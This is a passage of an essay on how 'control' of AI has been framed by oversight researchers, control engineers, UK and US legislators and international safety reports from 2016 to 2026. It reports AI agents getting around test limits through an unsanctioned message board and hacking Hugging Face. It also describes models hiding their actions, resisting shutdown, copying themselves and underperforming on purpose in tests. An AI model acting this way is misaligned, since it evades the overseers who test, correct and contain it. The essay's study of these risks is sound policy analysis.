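Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents, including proposed and existing laws, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. Twenty restrict government decisions made by "solely" automated means. Others stress that officials may depart from the computer's advice, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if a person gives those decisions "meaningful human review".

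Green objects that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make bad tools look acceptable. A legislature that would hesitate to let an unreliable program decide who stays in jail may allow it if a judge makes the final decision. If the judge can't tell when the program is wrong, the requirement gives everyone "a false sense of security". It also lets the agency and the company that sold the program blame the judge for mistakes.

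Some of the evidence comes from a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen, in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court dates if released before trial. Some participants saw a program's risk score, and their changes to it made the predictions less accurate on average. They were also poor at judging how accurate the program was. The scores tended to raise their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants.

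The participants were ordinary people online, not judges, and knew only a few facts about each defendant. This matters because a supervisor can hardly correct a program without information the program lacks.

The best evidence on the other side concerns people who did know more. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program to help staff decide which calls to a child welfare hotline to investigate. Virginia Eubanks reported in *Automating Inequality* that staff felt tempted to change their risk estimates to match the program's. But a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores, which let Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova test how staff responded. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. The staff had the details of the call and could look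 up the family's records, so they had independent grounds to doubt a score.

Green is probably right that a general requirement for human oversight guarantees very little, but that doesn't mean oversight always fails. It seems more likely to work when the overseer has time and separate information, and a law can require both. His proposal leaves room for this. An agency would first have to justify its use of the program in writing, with evidence that any human oversight will work. It could use the program only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

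The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad programs is harder to establish. Green shows that many laws allow governments to use a program only if a human is involved. To show that this condition does harm, one would also need to know what governments would have done without it. Some might have rejected the program, and others might have run it without any human oversight. His alternative could have the same fault, because a public consultation that few people read could make a poor program look respectable, just as a judge's signature might.

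Green writes about "oversight" and does not use Bostrom's term. He draws on Bainbridge and on research about how public officials use discretion. His argument that rules about people "in control" may provide very little control therefore grew from the same research as Zerilli's.

### The control engineers reply

Control engineers had used the phrase "the control problem" for decades before Bostrom did. Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, responded to Bostrom's version in "The Control Problem", his column in the April 2017 issue of IEEE Control Systems Magazine.

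Yampolskiy quotes the column at length. Chong defined the AI control problem as controlling future machines "more intelligent and powerful than human beings, posing an existential risk to humankind". He had taken this meaning from the debate among Bostrom and his colleagues, since it describes the same problem and uses their term "existential risk". He then claimed the problem for his own profession, writing that it was in essence "one of controlling controllers" and in principle not so different from the problems in control textbooks.

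Engineers do use one controller to control another. The grower with the heated greenhouse could add a second device that lowers the thermostat's target temperature whenever fuel is expensive. This works because the thermostat has no goal that a new target would frustrate. Bostrom's machine, however, would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, and would be better at planning than the people who tried. That is closer to a contest between players, which one branch of control theory studies, than to the usual textbook problem.

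Chong claimed only that it was "at least plausible" that control engineers could contribute. *Can we control robots?* (2019), a column in the trade magazine Control Global, is more confident. It treats robots as an outgrowth of industrial automation, so that everything engineers have learned from controlling factories applies to them. In its account, an AI "brain" reads many measurements and moves many motors, much as a factory controller adjusts its valves. The comparison is accurate for the motors but leaves out what the AI is trying to achieve.

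*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) makes the fullest case for the engineers' approach, arguing that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier complains that too much of this research consists of tests on particular models, which show how a model behaved under certain conditions but guarantee nothing about others. By contrast, an engineer designing an autopilot would want a proof that it stays stable across a known range of winds.

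A simplified example shows how the mathematics might apply to training a language model:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c · w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and u is the correction at each step. The score y measures some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as how toxic its answers are, and c describes how each parameter affects the score. The aim is to keep the score near a target without making large corrections.

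As an example of the method, take a single parameter at distance w from its ideal value, and ignore the noise. Suppose each step adds a penalty of w² + 2u², where u is the size of the correction. If the lowest possible total penalty from distance w is Pw², the best correction is u = Pw/(2 + P), and P must satisfy P² = P + 2. The positive solution is P = 2, so the best correction is half the distance. A parameter that starts 8 away from its ideal value will be 4 away after one step, then 2, then 1.

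If there is noise, the engineer can add a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from unreliable measurements. In a linear system like this one, with the usual bell-shaped noise, the engineer can design the filter and the correction rule separately, and the combination will still be the best possible.

The difficulty with the example is that the engineer must know the ideal parameter values and the list c beforehand. Developers can read every parameter of their own model, often many billions of them, but they don't know which values would make it trustworthy or exactly how each one affects its behaviour. Finding that out is a large part of alignment research.

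Perrier calls it a toy model and discusses the objection that real systems are too complex. Perrier replies that engineers have methods for uncertain systems, and that even a rough model may give useful limits on what a system will do. This is reasonable where someone can check the rough model against the real system, but less reassuring for a machine that may behave differently once it has new options, which was Bostrom's main worry.

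Another objection is that a machine may satisfy a formal objective as written without achieving its purpose. Perrier replies that this affects every method based on optimisation, not only control theory. This is a fair defence of control theory against competing methods, but it leaves Wiener's 1960 problem of the "colorful imitation" unsolved.

Perrier also uses "control" very broadly. The paper describes ten layers at which people can control an AI system. The lowest is its physical hardware, where control may mean managing heat. Higher up are training, the model's behaviour and the way several AI systems interact, and at the top are social measures such as regulation and impact assessments. Perrier builds this meaning from control theory and from recent research on "AI control", the study of how to use models safely even if they try to subvert their developers' safeguards. The paper therefore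 broadens the engineers' sense of the word more than Bostrom's, though someone who read only this paper might conclude that "control" had come to cover everything in responsible AI.

Engineers have since applied their vocabulary to ordinary language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training method as a feedback loop. People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the model to score well with that program. The paper treats the model as the system, human feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. Its history goes from Wiener's cybernetics through reinforcement learning to today's models and omits the debate about superintelligence.

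*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a safety filter that, as a model generates text, removes candidate words that would take the text past a set limit on toxicity. A safety system on a machine tool similarly overrides movements that would take the blade out of bounds. Offensive language is a standard concern of responsible AI, and here engineers treat it as a control problem in the engineering sense.

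The engineers' terms have also moved into AI safety. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) argues that alignment isn't enough for AI agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, because people also need to be able to halt, redirect or overrule them. Its requirements for "controllability" include authority, the ability to interrupt a system, and auditable records. Kalman's definition requires none of these. By his standard, two identical greenhouses heated by one boiler are uncontrollable, even if the boiler can be switched off instantly, because it can't control their temperatures independently.

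## 2016 to 2026: what legislators were told about control

In 2016, legislative committees in London and Washington began to ask what to do about AI. Their hearings and reports are easier to compare on four questions: what needs controlling, who should control it, what failure people feared, and what remedy they proposed. Bostrom's answers would be a superintelligence, its makers, harm to the makers' interests, and some mixture of confinement and well-chosen goals. For most of the decade, the committees gave quite different answers.

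### 2016 to 2018: liability, jobs and ethics

The first committee had access to people who could tell it about superintelligence. The written evidence for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) included a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and three other groups concerned with catastrophic risks. Article 36, the group that campaigned for meaningful human control of weapons, also sent evidence.

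The committee's report that October dealt mostly with other issues. According to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures to tackle challenges*, it asked for ways to avoid accidental bias, make decisions transparent, and verify that AI was "operating as intended". The last of these is the closest to Bostrom's concern, but the same requirement could apply to any simple machine. The main remedy, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2016), was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, highlighted the question of liability when nobody in a driverless car is in "control" in the usual sense. Here "control" means driving the car, and the failure at issue is an accident for which nobody is liable.

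Tania Mathias, the acting chair, compared the subject to *Star Wars* and said that existing machines had narrow roles. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* reported that she thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted scrutiny to begin at once.

Seven weeks later, Senator Ted Cruz chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", which his office described in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* as Congress's first hearing solely on AI. Cruz pointed to investment by China and said that the United States must "remain a global leader". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked the government to fund basic research, according to Route Fifty (2016). The Computing Research Association noted in *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) that members seemed particularly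 interested in removing barriers to innovation. Senator Bill Nelson was more worried about jobs. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" he asked, according to Inverse.

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which proposed an AI code for all sectors. One of the code's principles was that nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The committee also wanted the Law Commission, which reviews English law, to clarify who is liable when AI malfunctions.

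To "vest" power in a machine is to decide to give it that power, as an army does when it lets a drone choose targets. Bostrom's machine would gain power that nobody had decided to give it, so a rule about vesting wouldn't cover it. Some readers still took the report to be about that machine. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018) described the code as a way to reduce the risks of "AI outstripping human intelligence". Parliament's own announcement, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), discussed ethics and a boost to the economy.

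The committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, was still asking for action eight years later. In a debate on a possible moratorium on superintelligence, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he said his committee had recommended the "Warnock approach", a reference to Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry, which led to Britain's rules on research with human embryos. "Sadly it has not been followed," he said. By then he was describing superintelligence as the stated goal of the major AI companies.

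### May 2023: a warning about extinction becomes a question about jobs

The US Senate returned to the subject six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal opened his subcommittee's hearing with a recording in which an AI clone of his voice read a speech that ChatGPT had written about personal data, disinformation and inequality.

Later that morning, Blumenthal read out an old remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he then suggested to Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He said that jobs were his own biggest nightmare and asked what Altman's was.

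Altman did not correct Blumenthal. He talked about jobs and said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature", over which people had "a great deal of control". After two more answers about employment, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. Blumenthal thanked him and called the next senator.

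Blumenthal shares the blame for this with Altman, who twice had the chance to explain what he had meant by a threat to humanity's existence and did not.

Speakers at the hearing also meant different things by "control". Altman meant a user's command of a tool. Marcus called the new systems "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control" and gave examples of unreliable programs, such as a chatbot that invented a sexual harassment claim against a law professor. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said that AI systems were "within our control today, as are the solutions", apparently meaning that companies and lawmakers could still govern them. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted people to "control their virtual you", meaning their personal data.

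They also proposed different remedies. Altman suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, rather than the technology itself. Under Altman's scheme, a very capable model used only to tidy up emails would need a licence, but a crude program that turned down mortgage applicants would not. Montgomery's would put few rules on the email model and many on the mortgage program. Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level agency, an international body, and safety trials by independent scientists before a product's release.

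Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said that large companies were pleading with Congress to regulate them and that he couldn't recall that happening before. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he was one of at least four senators who supported a federal AI agency that day. Another firm, Akin Gump (2023), summarised the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security, any of which an agency could have worked on without considering Altman's old remark.

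Blumenthal had suggested "nutrition labels" for AI before he read the remark out, so the hearing's labelling proposal did not come from it either. He was thinking of chatbots that gave wrong answers about drug interactions, and wanted labels that told people how far to trust the content.

### July 2023: five kinds of control

The witnesses at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July were much more explicit. Stuart Russell defined the "problem of control" in terms of entities more powerful than people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" as a future risk, after discrimination and disinformation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected truly autonomous systems to pose risks in the longer term, but spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons.

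Senator Josh Hawley began his questions by asking "who controls this technology currently", by which he meant shareholders. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, and Amodei told him that Google didn't "control any board seats". Hawley said Microsoft's reported 49% stake in OpenAI was "not controlling, but it's awfully, awfully close". A few minutes later, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about a federal law to give people "control over the use of their name, image, and voice".

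Amodei used "control" in another sense when discussing models that anyone can download. A company that controls its model can change it, monitor how people use it, and cut off users who abuse it. After an "uncontrolled" release, the company can do none of this. It has lost control to other people, whether or not the model has goals of its own.

In the transcript, several senators discuss what Russell had said, but none repeats his phrase "the problem of control". This is evidence against the idea that politicians adopted the term and broadened its meaning. They already used the ordinary word "control" in many ways.

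Hawley's fear of rule by a few corporations didn't come from misunderstanding the witnesses. It bears on whom a superintelligence should obey, a question that Bostrom's definition leaves open. Bengio later made the related point that a country with power over a superhuman AI might stop being a democracy, so he wanted several allied countries to work on defences together.

Within a few minutes, the discussion moved from warnings about superhuman machines taking over to proposals for labelling what AI produces. Blumenthal took up Russell's joke that humanity had received an email from aliens announcing their arrival and had sent an out-of-office reply. People were now back in the office, he said, and AI would do harm "if we don't do something to control it". He then turned to the 2024 election. The witnesses proposed watermarks, compulsory labels, a big red frame around machine-made images,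 and an encrypted store of everything a model produces, so that platforms could check where a text came from. The press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, follows the same order, with the line about control at the top and election security as the first heading.

Blumenthal connected the warning about loss of control to licensing as well as to elections and jobs. In his opening statement, he went from "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios" to the need for an agency that would also research countermeasures, and then to a list of possible rules, starting with licences for high-risk development. In the second round, he again raised loss of control, imagining an AI that decided by itself to make a virus or poison Washington's water. Bengio thought that the right regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, though he gave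 no calculation.

### What the witnesses asked for and what they got

In July, Russell asked for an agency, a kill switch that someone would have to use if a system copied itself or broke into other computers, and the removal from the market of any system that broke certain rules. He thought recalls would do more for safety research than public money could. By his figures, start-ups trying to build general AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, far more than a government agency could match, but a company that couldn't sell its product until it had fixed the fault would have a strong reason to find out how the product worked.

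Bengio asked for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei asked for compulsory tests before release, money for the science of testing, and a secure supply of chips.

Blumenthal's own list matched much of this. It included licences, independent testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, watermarks, and access to data for researchers. He also seemed to favour "safety brakes" and a duty to report accidents, and the witnesses agreed with him on both.

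The bill he and Hawley had introduced was narrower. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have denied that protection to companies for what their AI produced. Witnesses at earlier hearings had said that the protection shouldn't apply to AI. The senators introduced the bill some weeks before Russell testified in July, so his testimony didn't influence it.

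A right to sue can make a company more careful, and Russell's argument for recalls partly applies to lawsuits too. But a court acts after the damage is done. That is reasonable when a professor has been defamed, but it would be little help against the failure Bostrom described, since there might be no survivors to bring a case.

In September 2023 the two senators published a framework for a broader law. It included an independent body to oversee companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or make systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. This was the closest thing to a licensing proposal that followed from the July warnings, although Altman had already suggested licences in May. It combined his approach with Montgomery's, but went no further than a framework. Four days later, the senators held their next hearing, with witnesses from Nvidia, Microsoft and Boston University's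 law school (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*).

In Britain, by contrast, a Lords committee made its competition proposal in opposition to the warnings about superintelligence. In its 2024 report on large language models, the committee complained that the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety", according to the technology lawyers' society SCL. The peers wanted more attention to near-term security and to the danger that a few firms would dominate the market and shape the rules in their own favour. Their chairman, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", DIGIT reported.

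### 2025 and 2026: from scenarios to incidents

In June 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians". Most of it concerned how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI, but Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI that then acted independently. That month the committee's leaders introduced a bill to keep AI developed by China and other adversaries out of federal agencies. The bill did not address the possibility of an American system escaping control.

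In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Russell had wanted a kill switch for two cases, one of which was a system breaking into other computers.

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how developers were preventing their systems from bypassing containment, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked how the chairman of a public research agency could keep that post while he took a lobbying job with Anthropic. She raised the risk of AI systems escaping a company's control and the risk of a company gaining influence over the state under separate headings.

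On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts the technology's progress, described how people might lose control without any machine rebelling. The leading companies plan to have AI do their research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he compares people today to managers with AI employees. Later they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on the AIs' own explanations to know what was happening. He put the chance that AI could do the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The board in his example has much the same job as Bainbridge's plant operator, who must supervise a computer that decides faster than anyone can check.

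Hawley wanted AI companies to be liable for the damage they caused. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Three years earlier he had wanted people to be able to sue AI companies because the companies were too powerful, but now his reason was that their machines had got out of control. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead, which had been Cruz's worry in 2016. They also discussed how to protect government computers, as reported by LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

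Other legislators had begun to propose bans on superintelligence itself. A week before the hearing, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban it permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Britain, more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament backed a similar ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government declined because it did not think a ban was the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

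Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, by contrast, focused on harms from systems already in use. It has taken evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, at a session that began with Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would supersede humans. But the summary of its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy, and people's right to a remedy. The committee found that powerful developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The systems in its examples profile prisoners or flag workers for discipline, and the committee treats their developers as the ones who need controlling.

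The Commons business committee came closest to Bostrom's four answers. It heard from Kokotajlo and other specialists on 13 October, and afterwards its chair, Liam Byrne, said that Parliament could not let AI companies "unleash dangers they cannot control" (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). His statement involves two layers of control, in which Parliament has to control the companies and the companies have to control the AI. This resembles Bostrom's pair of principal–agent problems with the public in the sponsor's place, although the public, unlike a sponsor, did not hire the companies.

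*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, followed in November and identified ten gaps in British regulation. Several concern what Bostrom called capability control: enforceable containment while a company is still training a model or using it internally, a power to stop a system, and stronger safeguards before an irreversible release. Others, such as liability, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, are more familiar from the responsible AI lists. The committee's argument is partly commercial, because it says AI can't spread through the economy if people don't trust it, and agents that break out of their tests damage that trust.

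### The answers side by side

Where the people at a hearing disagreed, the table gives the main positions.

| Hearing or report | What needs control | Who should control it | Feared failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons report, October 2016 | Robots, driverless cars, decision software | Developers, guided by a national commission | Bias, unexplained decisions, accidents with nobody liable | Standing commission; checks that AI works as intended |
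| Senate, November 2016 | The direction of AI development | US industry and government | Loss of the national lead; job losses | Research funding; fewer barriers |
| Lords report, April 2018 | The power people give to AI | Developers, under a shared code | AI that hurts, destroys or deceives people | AI code; clearer liability law |
| Senate, May 2023 | Capable models (Altman); risky uses (Montgomery); unreliable systems (Marcus) | A federal agency, companies, independent scientists | Job losses, disinformation, loss of privacy | Licences, tests, labels, liability |
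| Senate, July 2023 | Superhuman AI (Russell, Bengio); AI companies (Hawley) | Humanity and its governments; citizens through the courts | Takeover, biological attack; corporate rule | Agency, licences, tests, recalls; lawsuits |
| Lords report, 2024 | Language models and the firms that sell them | Government and regulators | Near-term security harms; a market run by a few firms | Open competition; transparency |
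| House China committee, June 2025 | Advanced AI, especially China's | The US government | A Chinese lead; loss of control by any country | Ban on adversaries' AI in federal agencies |
| Human rights committee report, September 2026 | AI that affects people's rights | Developers, under the law | Discrimination, intrusion, no redress | Legal duties on those best able to prevent harm |
| Senate, September 2026 | AI agents | Their developers | Break-ins; automated research that people can't follow | Liability; better-protected government computers |
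| Commons report, November 2026 | The most capable models, including unreleased ones | Government, with legal powers over companies | Agents that escape tests; releases nobody can undo; lost trust | Containment, power to stop, incident reports, liability |

### Vague words or other priorities?

One explanation for this variety is that broad wording let members agree on action without agreeing on the problem, and there is some good evidence for it. In July 2023, Blumenthal said that the new body's name mattered less than its powers, and at the end he celebrated "bipartisan unanimity" that the federal government should give guidance, which left open what the guidance would be about. Amodei recommended testing for this reason, calling it a "scaffolding" on which people could build "lots of different concerns", from misinformation to machines that copy themselves. *Guardrails for growth* similarly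 offers something to both members who fear AI and members who want more of it.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). This wording doesn't specify which humans, and both supporters and opponents of the ban that his government had turned down in September could agree with it.

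However, the words that brought the senators together in 2023 were "agency", "testing" and "guardrails". "Control" mostly showed up their differences.

A simpler explanation, that members had other priorities, accounts for more of what they did. Before any witness had spoken in July 2023, Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. He then asked about Google's shares, chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan contractors who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour cleaning up ChatGPT's training material. His office's account, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlights the same three subjects. A clearer definition of the control problem would hardly have changed his questions, since Russell had just given him one.

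Committees also ask about what falls within their remit. A human rights committee looks for breaches of rights, and a homeland security subcommittee asks about government computers, even if its members worry more about something else. Some of the differences in the table probably come from these remits, and are little evidence of what anyone thought "control" meant.

In the four months after the Hugging Face break-in, legislators proposed a permanent ban, lawsuits, and enforceable containment. Senators who had heard the same witnesses describe the break-in still disagreed about whether to slow down. This is rough evidence that vague language was not the main thing dividing legislators, because an incident they could all point to should then have brought their remedies closer together.

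## 2023 to 2026: loss of control enters official reports and law

Government officials and their scientific advisers were settling on a narrower phrase, "loss of control", while senators were using "control" for shareholdings, personal data and runaway machines. The narrower phrase soon appeared in an international scientific report, a European code of practice and a Californian law. Its definitions vary, and some of the differences affect what a company must do after an accident.

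### One sentence at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the British government hosted 27 other countries and the European Union to discuss the most capable AI models at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), mentions intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible sources of substantial risk.

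That sentence contains both rival terms. In 2018, Christiano had treated alignment as one way of coping with the control problem. In the declaration, poor alignment seems to cause a problem of control, although "relating to" is vague enough to fit either view.

The sentence's position is better evidence of what the governments meant. The paragraph before it lists fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and "appropriate human oversight" as matters to address. "Issues of control" come later, among the particular risks of the most capable models. Governments as different as those of China and the United States therefore agreed on a text that separated this kind of control from the responsible AI list. Their agreement on this separation counts against the common account.

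"Loss of control" was already in use at the summit, where one roundtable was titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The declaration's milder phrase, "issues of control", may have been easier for so many governments to accept. The declaration encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to prevent such issues, but set no requirements.

### Active and passive loss of control

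The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to the Senate that July. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and its advisory panel included nominees of 30 governments.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. It uses "loss of control" for any scenario in which general-purpose AI is running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

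The word "anyone's" excludes cases in which some person still controls the system. If a thief copies a model and runs it at home, the thief controls that copy, even though the developer doesn't. The definition also excludes the "uncontrolled" releases Amodei described to the Senate, as long as the people who download the model can direct it. A dictator with a perfectly obedient machine hasn't lost control either. In this respect the definition is close to Bostrom's second principal–agent problem, which is between a project and its machine.

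Unlike Bostrom's definition, the report's doesn't mention superintelligence. The report describes "control-undermining capabilities", which would enable a system to escape human control if it used them. It lists ten that researchers have proposed, including deception, persuasion, offensive hacking, and the ability to make and maintain copies of itself. Experts hadn't agreed on which combinations would be enough for a system to escape control. The answer depends partly on the safeguards around the system, so the same system might be controllable in one company and not in another.

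Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions and then stop overseeing them properly, because the decisions are too fast or complicated to follow or because people trust the system too much to check. Competition can make this worse, because a company that checks everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

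Suppose a group of hospitals lets an AI system schedule its operations. After ten years, nobody on the staff can draw up a schedule or tell a good one from a bad one. The system has never resisted anyone, and the hospitals could switch it off at any time, but the staff would then not know which patients should have surgery the next day.

Passive loss of control is much the same as the problem Bainbridge found among plant operators, and Bengio and colleagues partly base it on research into automation bias. They knew both bodies of work, and they broadened "loss of control" to cover the operator's problem as well as Bostrom's. But the broader meaning had little effect even within their report, which notes that passive scenarios have received little study and then spends the rest of the section on active ones.

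Active loss of control can also be intentional. Some AI researchers think humanity should give way to superior machines, and one determined person with a capable enough system might tell it to resist interference and ignore all later instructions. In Bostrom's terms, failure to solve the first principal–agent problem, between the sponsor and the staff, would cause failure to solve the second, between the project and its AI system.

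### The 2026 edition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changes the definition of loss of control so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", although its summary keeps the older phrase about having no clear path to regaining control.

The two wordings can give different answers because the older one depends on what people know and the newer one on what recovery would cost. Suppose copies of an AI agent are running without permission all over a cloud company's network, and engineers know that closing the network for a week would remove every copy, at a cost of $20 billion. The older wording arguably doesn't apply, because they have a clear path to regaining control, but the newer one does. If instead nobody has any idea what to do on Monday, and somebody finds a free fix on Tuesday, the situation on Monday fits the older wording but not the newer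 one.

The 2026 report also gives less space to passive loss of control, which the 2025 report covered in its main text and in a diagram. A footnote now explains that the section is about the active kind, and refers readers to a section on human autonomy for similar scenarios. That section reports, for example, that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Most of the evidence relevant to the hospitals example is therefore now under "autonomy". The meaning of "loss of control" has narrowed slightly, partly reversing its expansion a year earlier.

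The 2026 edition also puts more emphasis on where people use a system. It lists three conditions for loss of control: the system must be capable enough, it must tend to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities to copy itself than an agent that can rent computers. This emphasis on opportunity brings back something like Bostrom's capability control. Meanwhile, a research programme on limiting the harm that models can do if they turn out to be misaligned has taken the name "AI control".

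*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks, but the definition is broader than that. A harmless program that nobody could ever delete would be permanently outside people's control, yet it would only be a nuisance. The 2025 edition had pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

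Not everyone has adopted the narrower definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the phrase "no clear path" and allows that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly independent systems. It also includes cases in which AI systems gradually acquire more economic, cultural and political influence. Under this definition, the hospitals might be a small part of a loss of control that no single decision caused.

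### Why officials might prefer the phrase

"Loss of control" names an event, while "the control problem" and "alignment" name something researchers are trying to achieve. It is much easier to write rules about an event, because a regulator can ask a company how likely it is or require a report within a set number of days if it happens.

The phrase "loss of control" was also used in other kinds of regulation, with various meanings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how officials and researchers use the phrase and found that it could mean a car skidding off its intended path, an aircraft leaving its flight path, somebody mislaying radioactive material or, in cybersecurity, a leak of personal data.

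Stix and colleagues also reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Most of the works never used the phrase, and the researchers suspect it is a fairly new name for this category of threat. If so, officials and their advisers have mostly replaced the name for older worries rather than broadened its meaning. But the 130 works were a selection, and the review can't show who used the phrase first.

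### What developers have to do

By the end of 2025, control of advanced AI had entered three influential policy texts from Europe and the United States.

| Text | Relevant wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"; "loss of control" that causes death or injury | Binding |
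| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Research on "AI control systems" | Government policy, with no duties for developers |

The European code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, only a small number of companies with the most advanced models need the safety chapter. The chairs who led its drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text.

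The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, so a company that signs can't decide that it is irrelevant to its model. The company has to write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to reduce the risk, and where necessary hold the model back, restrict it or recall it. The weak point is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

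Some of the code's details closely resemble Bostrom's concerns. Testers must guard against a model that deliberately does badly to hide its abilities. The definition of "insider threats" covers hostile acts by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees, and one list of precautions includes both background checks on staff and sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Bostrom had separated these measures, putting background checks under the first principal–agent problem and boxing under the second.

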